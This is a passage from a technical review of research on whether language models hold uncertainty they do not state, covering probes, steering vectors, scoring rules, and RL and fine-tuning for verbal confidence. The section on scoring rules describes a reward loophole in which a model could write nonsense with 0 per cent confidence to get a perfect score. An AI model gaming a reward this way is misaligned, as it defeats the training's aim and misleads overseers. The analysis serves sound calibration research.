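The near-zero cosine is weak evidence of a failed readout because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 activations per layer at each token, so the standard deviation is about 0.017, and the observed cosine of just under 0.04 is not far from what unrelated directions would produce.

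More importantly, perpendicular weights can give correlated predictions. If $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the two weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations $\mathbf{h}$, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h},\, \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}}$$

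The cosine uses the same formula without $\Sigma$. Suppose a model has two activations, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. One probe reads only the first activation, with weights (1, 0), and the other reads only the second, with weights (0, 1). The cosine is 0, but the probes' predictions have a correlation of 0.8.

Miao and Ungar recognise part of this problem, and some tests in their appendix avoid it. When they predicted the ratings using only the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, they explained at most 5.6 per cent of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. This is better evidence than the cosine that the ratings are only weakly linked to the accuracy signal, but it doesn't show where the link fails. If a model's ratings barely track its accuracy, good probes for the two must make nearly unrelated predictions, whether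 the accuracy signal never reaches the rating or reaches it but has little effect on it.

They also report that the relationship reverses when a model solves a problem and rates its confidence in the same reply. For this comparison, they computed the confidence and accuracy directions as differences between average activations, such as those for high and low ratings. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it did both. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem disturbs the rating.

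The timing makes that explanation doubtful. The combined prompt asked for the rating first and the solution second, and the researchers state that they used activations from the end of the prompt throughout, before the model had started to reason. The reversal may come from the different wording of the prompt or from the model preparing for a different task. The cosine also depends heavily on the method, since the probe weights had given a value near zero, rather than +0.26, for the same model.

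### Steering tuned models with a base model's vector

The same study offers one of the few direct links between base and tuned models. Miao and Ungar computed a confidence vector in each base model and added it to the tuned version's activations. The table shows the tuned models' average stated confidence when the vector was added at different strengths.

| Tuned model | Strength −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.75 |
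|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 90.2 |

Post-training evidently did not destroy the direction that controls the confidence rating. The vector Miao and Ungar transferred was for stated confidence, not accuracy, so its survival shows only that the tuned model still has a direction that raises or lowers the figure it states. A model could have such a direction without any internal information about which of its answers were wrong. The result therefore does not establish their suggestion that overconfidence in tuned models is a failure to read out a signal that is still there.

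The way they built the vector supports this reading. They gave the base models each question with eleven different notes, ranging from advice to assume that it was probably wrong to no advice. They then compared the activations behind high and low ratings of the same question. Comparing within a question removes the effect of its difficulty, but the ratings differed largely because of the notes. In signal detection terms, the vector probably moves the criterion and provides little information about sensitivity.

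In their final experiment, the researchers use the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a problem, then steer its rating by the amount expected to match that estimate. On competition mathematics, this cut the calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral and from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama. This shows that a rating can carry the information in a probe. However, the researchers trained the probe on labelled answers and connected it to the rating themselves, so the result does not show that the model makes this connection on its own.

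### Components that raise the rating

If a habit of stating high confidence figures overrides a useful signal, weakening the habit should lower the figures mainly for doubtful answers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) weakened such a habit in *Wired for Overconfidence*, so their results can test this prediction.

Researchers studied two tuned models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and asked for the rating again. To find the source of inflated confidence, they examined the cases where the model gave the correct answer a much lower rating than its own wrong answer.

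They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the preference for high figures over low ones. In Qwen, cutting 3,000 of the 527,743 connections removed 75 to 79 per cent of that preference. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and usually at least eight of the top ten were the same from one set of questions to another. Only about three of the top ten in Qwen were also among the top ten for recalling the answer. In further tests on Qwen, the components responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. This agrees with Kumaran's finding about commitment, although the way the cases were selected made this result more likely.

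The researchers greatly improved calibration by intervening on the top ten components, either replacing their output with a fixed average or subtracting part of an "overconfidence" vector from it. The table gives results for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions that covers many obscure subjects.

| Intervention | ECE | Brier score | Brier score minus ECE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.170 |
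| Fixed average | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.142 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

The last column helps to separate lower confidence from better discrimination. If $\bar c$ is the average confidence and $p$ the accuracy, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = (\bar c - p)^2 + p(1-p) + \mathrm{Var}(c) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z)$$

The first term depends only on the average level of confidence. Only the final covariance term rewards higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the first term equals ECE squared, and correcting the average level accounts for 0.325 of the 0.334 improvement from the fixed average, or about 97 per cent.

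A forecaster that states its own accuracy as its confidence in every answer scores $p(1-p)$, which is 0.161 when accuracy is about 20 per cent. If that was Llama's accuracy, its corrected ratings were no better than giving every answer the same number. At an accuracy of 25 per cent, the constant forecaster would score 0.188 and the corrected ratings would beat it. The lower accuracy is plausible because the ratings before the intervention were nearly constant and had a remainder of 0.170, which implies an accuracy of about 22 per cent.

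A model that states 50% confidence in every answer gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy. On MMLU, Qwen's best score after the intervention was 0.263, which is worse, and Llama's was 0.242, which is only slightly better. These interventions lowered confidence, but the resulting ratings would be of little use for picking out wrong answers.

Steering at a strength of 0.5 gave the most promising result. Its Brier score of 0.146 on PopQA is better than always stating the same confidence would achieve, unless Llama's accuracy was below about 18 per cent, so the steered ratings probably separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Steering is also a fairer test of whether a signal was overridden, because subtracting a vector preserves the differences between answers, while replacing a component's output with an average deletes anything it conveyed about the particular answer.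 But Zhao and colleagues measured ECE, Brier scores and reliability curves, not AUROC, so it is unclear whether the steered ratings separated right answers from wrong ones any better than the original ratings did.

Their results are therefore good evidence that a mechanism pushes confidence ratings up. They are much weaker evidence that it hides a useful signal, because in most settings weakening the mechanism seems to have lowered confidence in both good and bad answers.

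### Why the studies point in different directions

The findings conflict less than the papers' conclusions do, partly because the researchers asked for different ratings.

| Study | Main models | What the model rated | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Tuned, 7 to 27 billion parameters | An answer already in the prompt | A signal about the answer reaches the rating |
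| Kumaran | Tuned, mostly 27 billion parameters or more | Its own answer | Much of that signal concerns commitment |
| Miao and Ungar | Base and tuned, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Whether it could solve a problem | Question difficulty has little influence on the rating |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tuned, mainly 3 billion parameters | Its own answer | Some components add confidence regardless of correctness |

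A model could fit all four descriptions. It might evaluate each answer as it finishes writing it, mostly by how settled the answer seems, without using much of what it has computed about the question's difficulty. A general bias towards high figures might then raise the confidence it states. Some of the model's uncertainty would affect the stated figure, some would have no effect on it, and some would be overridden by the bias.

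Model size probably matters, but it cannot explain all of the differences. Three of the studies include versions of Qwen2.5 7B. For the tuned version, Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65, while Zhao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.647. Kumaran and colleagues used ten verbal categories for trivia questions, and Zhao and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 99 for PopQA. Overconfidence can produce an ECE of 0.647 only if accuracy is below about 35 per cent, so harder questions explain some of the gap. The rating format could explain more of it. In Kumaran's later study, Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 to more than 98 per cent of its answers on MMLU-Pro when asked for a number, but its ratings on a scale of ten categories varied enough to analyse.

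The timing of the request also limits what information a rating can draw on. Kumaran and colleagues found that the information behind Gemma's rating came mainly from the tokens of its answer. The models in Miao and Ungar's rating task never produced an answer, so a weak link between accuracy and confidence in that task does not rule out a stronger one when models answer first.

The effect of tuning is the least certain. Miao and Ungar's central measurements come from a base model, so they cannot show that RLHF disconnected anything. Their tuned Qwen and Llama models stated an average confidence of about 88, well above any of the base models' averages. But the base averages are unstable. For Llama on MMLU without steering, one table gives 48.5 and another gives 18.7. None of the four studies followed a model through its training stages, so the upward push that Zhao and colleagues found could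 come from instruction tuning, preference training or tendencies already present in the base model.

The methods are also better suited to models that sometimes report low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues needed answers rated "No chance" to build their steering vector, and Miao and Ungar needed ratings below 25 for theirs. A model that states 95 for everything gives no low ratings to compare with the high ones. The clearest evidence that a signal reaches the report therefore comes from models whose reports vary, and it may not apply to models that almost always state high confidence.

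## Can training bring out uncertainty that prompting does not?

Fine-tuning can make a model's confidence ratings vary even if it used to rate every answer 95. Researchers can train the model on examples of suitable ratings, or reward it when its ratings match its accuracy, and then test whether it rates new answers higher when they are correct than when they are wrong. If it does, the model may already have had usable information about its errors, but the training may also have taught it something it didn't know.

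### What better ratings could mean

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 95 for every answer, and after training on thousands of labelled answers its ratings have an AUROC of 0.85. The model may have had unexpressed uncertainty if it already had a signal that tracked its errors, which training then connected to the rating. Or its uncertainty may have been absent until it learned from the labels that it usually gets questions about minor footballers wrong, and began lowering its rating whenever a question mentioned one. The AUROC doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a classifier that could only tell easy questions from hard ones also had an AUROC of 0.85 in the earlier example.

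One control is to use little training data, since a model should need fewer examples to connect an existing signal to its rating than to learn which topics it handles badly. But a model can learn a lot about difficulty from a few hundred questions. Ghosh and colleagues' word-count classifier was trained on at most 500 questions and still predicted disagreement on obscure topics fairly well.

Researchers can also train a second model on shuffled targets, so that each question gets the rating meant for another. This model is trained on the same answers and the same mix of ratings, but it cannot learn which rating belongs to which question. Comparing the two models rules out general effects of fine-tuning, such as a new answer format. As with probes, the comparison cannot rule out that the model trained on unshuffled ratings has only learned to recognise hard questions.

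Unfamiliar domains are a better test of that, as they are for probes. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) made generalisation to such domains one of the main questions in their work on supervised fine-tuning, *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*.

Finally, researchers can train a probe on the model's activations before fine-tuning. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's confidence ratings do after fine-tuning, training may have only taught the model to state a signal it already had. If the ratings do much better than the probe, either training added information or the probe missed some. The probe may itself be detecting question difficulty, so this control works best together with the others.

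### Why a scoring rule rewards honest ratings

The expected Brier score is lowest when a model states its true chance of being right, as shown earlier. If that chance is 30 per cent and the model states a confidence of $c$, the expected score is

$$0.3(1-c)^2 + 0.7c^2 = c^2 - 0.6c + 0.3 = (c-0.3)^2 + 0.21$$

Stating 30 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 50 per cent and 0.63 for stating 95 per cent. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between $c$ and the result, its expected value would be $0.3(1-c) + 0.7c = 0.3 + 0.4c$, and the model would do best by stating 0 per cent.

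Reinforcement learning can include such a score in the reward. A program checks the answer and scores the confidence rating, so nobody has to specify which rating the model should have given. This differs from RLHF with reward models that give higher scores to high confidence whatever the quality of the answer.

Rewarding the Brier score alone leaves a loophole. An honest rating of an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p$ is zero. A model could therefore write nonsense, state 0 per cent and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for a right answer. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value are

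$$R = z - (c-z)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward for rating it honestly is $p^2$, which is 0.09 at 30 per cent and 0.36 at 60 per cent. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and rating it honestly. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier penalty from a reward for correctness.

The logarithmic score, $\log c$ for a right answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, is also proper, but even with an extra point for a right answer, a model can still score better by giving nonsense with a confidence of 0. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, rated honestly, would earn $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average, while the nonsense would earn 0.

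### Results from two reward schemes

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on trivia questions using the logarithmic score. They avoided the loophole by keeping the answers fixed. The model first answered a question, and training then rewarded only the tokens of its confidence rating, a whole number from 0 to 10.

| Source of confidence, on new trivia questions | ECE | AUROC |
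|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy was 63.1 per cent before and after training, so the model probably did not improve its ratings by switching to answers that were easier to judge. The trained ratings did slightly better than the probe, although the methods used somewhat different answers.

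Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the model already had information about its errors and that training enabled it to use it. The transfer results give this some support. On medical exam questions, which were not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665, while a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.551. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after). The model had therefore learned more than which trivia topics it tends to get wrong, though that may be part of what it learned, since the gains were much smaller than on trivia.

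Damani and colleagues used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), to train a Qwen2.5 7B base model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. For comparison, they trained the same base model with RLVR, which rewards only correct answers.

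| Confidence measure | AUROC, same kind of question | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR model, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLVR model, probe | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RLVR model, answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| RLVR model, separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR model, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On the training task, the RLVR model was right 63 per cent of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, exactly what it would have got by stating 100 per cent confidence in every answer. Yet its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, so it had information about which answers were right that was not reflected in its stated confidence. The probe, which used only the last layer, had an AUROC of 0.55, and a researcher who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the model had almost no such information.

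In the same experiment, prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before rating its answer reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without that analysis and 0.03 with it. Much of this improvement comes from a lower average rating. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's Brier score was 0.23, close to the 0.24 it would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy of 61.7 per cent. With the analysis, the score was 0.21, so the ratings contained somewhat more information about individual answers.

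A model could learn new ratings simply by checking whether the supporting paragraphs were missing. This would rank its answers fairly well without assessing the answers themselves. The classifier, a second copy of the base model that read the question and the solution, did nearly as well as RLCR on these questions. Checking for missing paragraphs would not explain why RLCR kept almost all of its AUROC on the other sets. But its ratings there were still far too high on average, with an ECE of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

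### A failed attempt and a later rescue

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model target ratings to imitate. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) registered a plan to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence rating that summarises its own repeated answers. He sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target rating by how many were correct, from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for all ten.

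The target that Cacioli calls self-consistency is a success rate, because it depends on the answer key. If Gemma gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers agree perfectly but the target is still 5 per cent. The training can therefore teach the model about repeated errors, which agreement between samples alone cannot reveal.

Before training, nearly all of Gemma's confidence ratings were at the maximum, and they had an AUROC of 0.554 on 1,000 new questions. A probe on its last layer had an AUROC of 0.805, so information that separates correct from incorrect answers was evidently available, at least to the probe.

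The registered plan used only questions for which Gemma's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn to imitate mistakes. This left 1,107 questions, almost all with a target confidence near 95. With so few examples of low confidence, the model learned to output 95. AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent, and the registered decision rule required Cacioli to stop.

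He then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a model trained on shuffled targets. The new ratings were almost all 5 or 95. Gemma was right on 22.3 per cent of the answers it rated 5 and 77.1 per cent of those it rated 95, so the ratings worked as a rough warning but not as probabilities. Accuracy fell to 49.7 per cent. It had fallen just as far with the filter in place, so imitating wrong answers is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

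Cacioli's result with the unfiltered version deserves less trust than a successful prediction, because he devised that version after the first one failed and tested it on the same questions. A researcher who keeps changing the data, the loss or the length of training may eventually find a version that happens to work on a particular test set. Still, the change fixed an obvious fault, the gap between the real and shuffled targets is too large to be sampling noise, and he labels the result exploratory. But it comes from one small model and one random seed, and he reports a gain in AUROC of 0.168 although the two values differ by 0.220. The result is a good reason to register and repeat the unfiltered version, but it is weak evidence about other models.

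The transfer result needs similar caution. On MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2 to 77.4 per cent. Training on trivia probably did not teach Gemma that much about academic subjects, and its answer format also changed. The model with shuffled targets gave readable answers to only 66 of 498 questions, so it is a poor comparison here.

Cacioli points out that his model may have learned surface features of the questions it always or never gets right. The shuffled targets cannot rule this out. His failed first attempt also shows that fine-tuning can fail even when a model's activations contain a good signal.

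### When training never sees a low rating

Reinforcement learning can fail for a similar reason even when the reward is well designed, because it learns only from ratings the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5 per cent of the ratings were below 50, and most wrong answers also had high ratings.

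They show mathematically why this slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states figure $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all figures. The model computes a raw score $\eta_i$ for each figure before converting the scores to probabilities. The slope that training follows is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

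Suppose a model can output only 95 or 30 as its confidence, and its answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The expected Brier reward is −0.63 for "95" and −0.21 for "30", so "30" is the better rating. If the model outputs each half the time, the slope for "30" is 0.106. If it outputs "30" only 1 per cent of the time, the slope is 0.004, about 25 times smaller.

If training draws eight replies to each question, there is also a 92 per cent chance that none of them contains "30". In that case, training cannot reward the model for giving a lower rating. GRPO, the algorithm used here, rescales rewards within each group of replies, which can strengthen the update from a low rating only if one of the replies contains it.

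When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using few different ratings for each question. Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They draw 50 replies to each question and compute the success rate $q$. The target rating for a reply is then

$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

If the model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, a correct reply gets a confidence target of 65 per cent and a wrong one gets 15 per cent. Correct replies therefore get higher targets, but the average target is 30 per cent, which matches the model's accuracy. Because 61 per cent of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 100 per cent, the researchers also sample the same number of replies at each target value. They train the confidence ratings on all replies but the reasoning and answers only on correct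 ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Starting with CalibSFT improved average AUROC and ECE for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, on mathematics and other tasks, and average accuracy rose slightly. But RLCR alone had already raised AUROC on the test sets, despite the flat curve during training, so the concentrated ratings slowed the model's progress without preventing it.

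The supervised step alone lowered AUROC on other tasks from 0.657 to 0.612. Some of what the model learned from it was probably specific to mathematics. Adding the step to RLCR raised AUROC on other tasks by only 0.019, and the larger benefit on those tasks was a lower average rating.

If reinforcement learning fails to produce informative confidence ratings, researchers should check how often the model gave low ratings during training before concluding that it had no uncertainty signal. The failure would be stronger evidence that the signal was absent if low ratings were common than if they almost never occurred.

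### Training ratings to match a probe

If a model's activations contain a signal of uncertainty, researchers can use it as the training target for stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a reasoning model's activations just before it gave its answer. They then replaced the confidence in the model's own replies with the probe's estimate and fine-tuned a base model from the same family on 10,000 of these edited replies. The fine-tuned model states its confidence without the probe.

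Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on replies with new confidence ratings raised its AUROC from 0.715 to 0.783 and lowered its ECE from 0.542 to 0.113 on three factual question sets outside the training data. Fine-tuning on the same replies with their original ratings gave an AUROC of 0.723 and an ECE of 0.522, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new ratings.

Comparing training targets provides some of the best evidence that training used an existing signal. Xi and colleagues trained another copy on each question's actual success rate, which estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe did. That copy did worse, with an AUROC of 0.747 and an ECE of 0.227. Training on targets that kept the spread of values from the success rates but followed the probe's ranking of the training replies reduced ECE to 0.145. If training had taught a new skill from the labels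 alone, the more accurate labels should have worked better. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because its activations already encode it, whereas it has to memorise whatever else affects the success rates.

The probe's targets can still reflect question difficulty. Xi and colleagues found that the probe mainly identified which questions the model could answer. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, its average AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen. The main experiment also started from a base model, so it provides little evidence about a tuned model's ability to report its confidence. They repeated the experiment starting from the reasoning model and got similar results on the new question sets (AUROC 0.774, ECE 0.135).

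They also tested *ConfTuner*, which trains the final rating directly with a loss based on the Brier score. It had a higher AUROC on the new sets (0.815), but its replies were sometimes inconsistent. Among replies that mentioned confidence during the reasoning, the final rating differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for the model trained on the probe's estimates.

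In a follow-up preprint, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli used probes to set the training targets for eight tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, the trained confidence recovered 91 to 115 per cent of the probes' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Results for three models were stable over six random seeds each, which makes the idea behind the Gemma rescue more credible. For a 70-billion-parameter model, training closed 66 per cent of the gap, but only when he read the confidence from the probabilities of the possible ratings. In some cases, the printed rating still failed even though those probabilities were informative.

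### A score at the end or a warning on the way

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares two outputs that a model could learn to produce. One is a confidence score after the answer, trained with a reward of $2c - c^2$ for right answers and $-c^2$ for wrong ones, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 35.8 per cent. Always stating 35.8 per cent confidence would give a worse Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model's confidence scores carried information about individual answers.

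The other is a marker that the model can write during its reasoning to show that it is uncertain. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer costs 2 points without it and nothing with it. If the marker doesn't change the answer, using it pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p < 0.57$$

On average over six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38 to 59 per cent. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7 to 28.5 per cent, but this may only reflect better formatting, because grading depended on a proper answer line and the share of replies with one rose from 59 to nearly 100 per cent.

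Training the final score barely changed the overall geometry of the model's activations, while training the marker changed its late layers substantially. The paper concludes that training the score sharpened an existing signal, while training the marker required a new internal state. That is plausible, but similar geometry is weak evidence that the model learned nothing new, because a small change in activations can be enough for it to learn a useful distinction.

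### Which results meet the controls

| Study | Training examples | Control for the targets | AUROC on other question sets, before and after | AUROC of trained ratings and of a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Two passes through a trivia set | None in the main experiments | 0.51 to 0.66 (medicine) | 0.86 and 0.82 |
| Damani and colleagues | 20,000 | Reward for correctness only | 0.54 to 0.68 | 0.69 and 0.55 |
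| Cacioli, Gemma rescue | 2,000 | Shuffled targets | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.77 and 0.81 |
| Xi and colleagues | 10,000 | Original ratings kept | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.85 and 0.86 (on MMLU) |

The Gemma rescue comes closest to using all four controls but is the least secure result. Xi and colleagues have the best combination of evidence: the trained ratings match the earlier probe, the original ratings do not work as targets, and more accurate labels work less well. Rewarding Doubt has the most demanding test of transfer, from trivia to medicine. Damani and colleagues took their probe from the RLVR model, so it does not measure what the base model had before training.

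These results make it likely that several models had usable information about which questions they could answer. They provide much less evidence about whether a model can distinguish its right and wrong answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues also found errors that training did not expose. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option in all four orderings of a multiple-choice question's options, the probe's average confidence was 0.67, and the trained ratings also stayed high.

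## What can studies that rely on stated confidence conclude?

The conclusions of many studies based on verbalised confidence don't depend on whether the model has uncertainty that it never states. For example, a hospital that worries about a chatbot misleading its doctors needs to know what confidence the chatbot states and how often it is wrong, and the hospital can measure both.

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from confidence reports.

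| Conclusion about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Communication: what the model tells users | "It states 95 for most answers" | Reports, collected with prompts like those of real users |
| Prediction: how well the reports predict errors | "Answers it rates 95 are right 70 per cent of the time" | Reports and an answer key |
| Internal uncertainty: what uncertainty the model has | "It cannot tell when it is wrong" | Reports, an answer key and at least one other measurement |

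Studies that rely on stated confidence can draw conclusions about what a model communicates and how well its ratings predict whether its answers are correct. Stated confidence alone cannot show that a model lacks uncertainty, but ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones do show that the model has some internal signal of uncertainty. That signal is at least as informative as the ratings and may be more so.

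The mix of questions also limits conclusions about prediction. The earlier forecaster who always states 60 was perfectly calibrated overall, but *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a figure can still be badly wrong for particular topics or levels of difficulty. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the forecaster gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones right, the stated 60 is 30 points too low for the easy questions and 30 points too high for the hard ones.

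### Overconfident like people?

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including the life-expectancy test described earlier. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and got 79 per cent right. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. GPT-4o stated 86 per cent confidence on logic questions and got 36 per cent right, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 84 per cent on reading questions and got 98 per cent right.

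Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and the paper describes the models as "like people, too sure they are right". Michael and colleagues tested no people, so the comparison relies on earlier human studies that used different questions and ways of asking.

Similar patterns can also have different causes. On the life-expectancy questions, the models stated 34.2 per cent on average for the 1-year margin, where the true chance was 9.6 per cent, and 80.5 per cent for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0 per cent. A model that knew the true chance $p$ exactly but pulled every figure towards the middle of the scale by stating $29 + 0.56p$ would give about 34 and 80.5 per cent, which matches the data. A model with only a vague idea of the true chances could produce much the same averages by reporting honestly. The hard-easy effect is therefore a finding about prediction,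 and it does not show whether the model's uncertainty or its reporting is at fault.

The correlations are more informative about internal uncertainty, because they set a lower bound on how well a model's internal uncertainty tracks the true chance. The average correlation between stated confidence and the true chance was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Some of that difference may come from memory, since a model that has memorised the life table can calculate the chance from it. An automated judge found clear use of specific life-table values in about 71 per cent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in none from Claude Haiku 3.

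Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. The replies were far too few to affect the averages, but they matter to anyone using the study to describe what models tell users.

### Medical questions without a right answer

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added increasingly strong warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete. In another, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

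| Model | Mean confidence, no warning | Mean confidence, strongest warning | Mean confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 89.5% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.8% | 89.5% | 97.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 23.8% |

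The warnings removed no information from the questions, and they barely changed stated confidence or accuracy (GPT-5's accuracy went from 82.8 to 83.6 per cent). Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret the small change in confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a perfectly calibrated model's confidence should also have barely changed.

Removing the correct option is a better test. Llama 3 then usually chose a wrong option, and its average stated confidence was higher than on the intact questions. This supports a worrying conclusion about communication, because a doctor who trusted the stated confidence would be badly misled.

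The experiment says less about internal uncertainty. The clinical facts were all still in the question, so a model that knew the missing answer could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as untrue. More importantly, the average token probability of Llama 3's chosen option was only 0.280. With four options, the most likely one can never have a probability below 0.25, so the model seems to have spread its probability almost evenly while stating 97 per cent. (The paper presents the gap between these two figures as 0.814, but that number is stated confidence minus accuracy. The actual difference is 0.69.)

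Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that current models "lack inherent mechanisms for uncertainty awareness", but their own result for Llama 3 suggests unexpressed uncertainty instead. When the questions were missing an option, the model's token probabilities were spread evenly. This result needs checking because the results table for the intact questions has no token probabilities. It is therefore unclear whether the missing option caused the even spread or whether this way of reading the probabilities always gives one.

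### Two debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. The main set-ups had 60 debates each.

| Set-up | Mean bet, opening | Mean bet, closing |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| A model against its own copy | 64.1 | 75.2 |
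| The same, told that the odds are exactly 50 per cent | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Prompt to consider losing as well as winning | 67.0 | 70.1 |

This design can show overconfidence without an answer key. Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated debaters' bets must average 50 across both sides. An average of 83.3 is 33 points too high, regardless of which side won.

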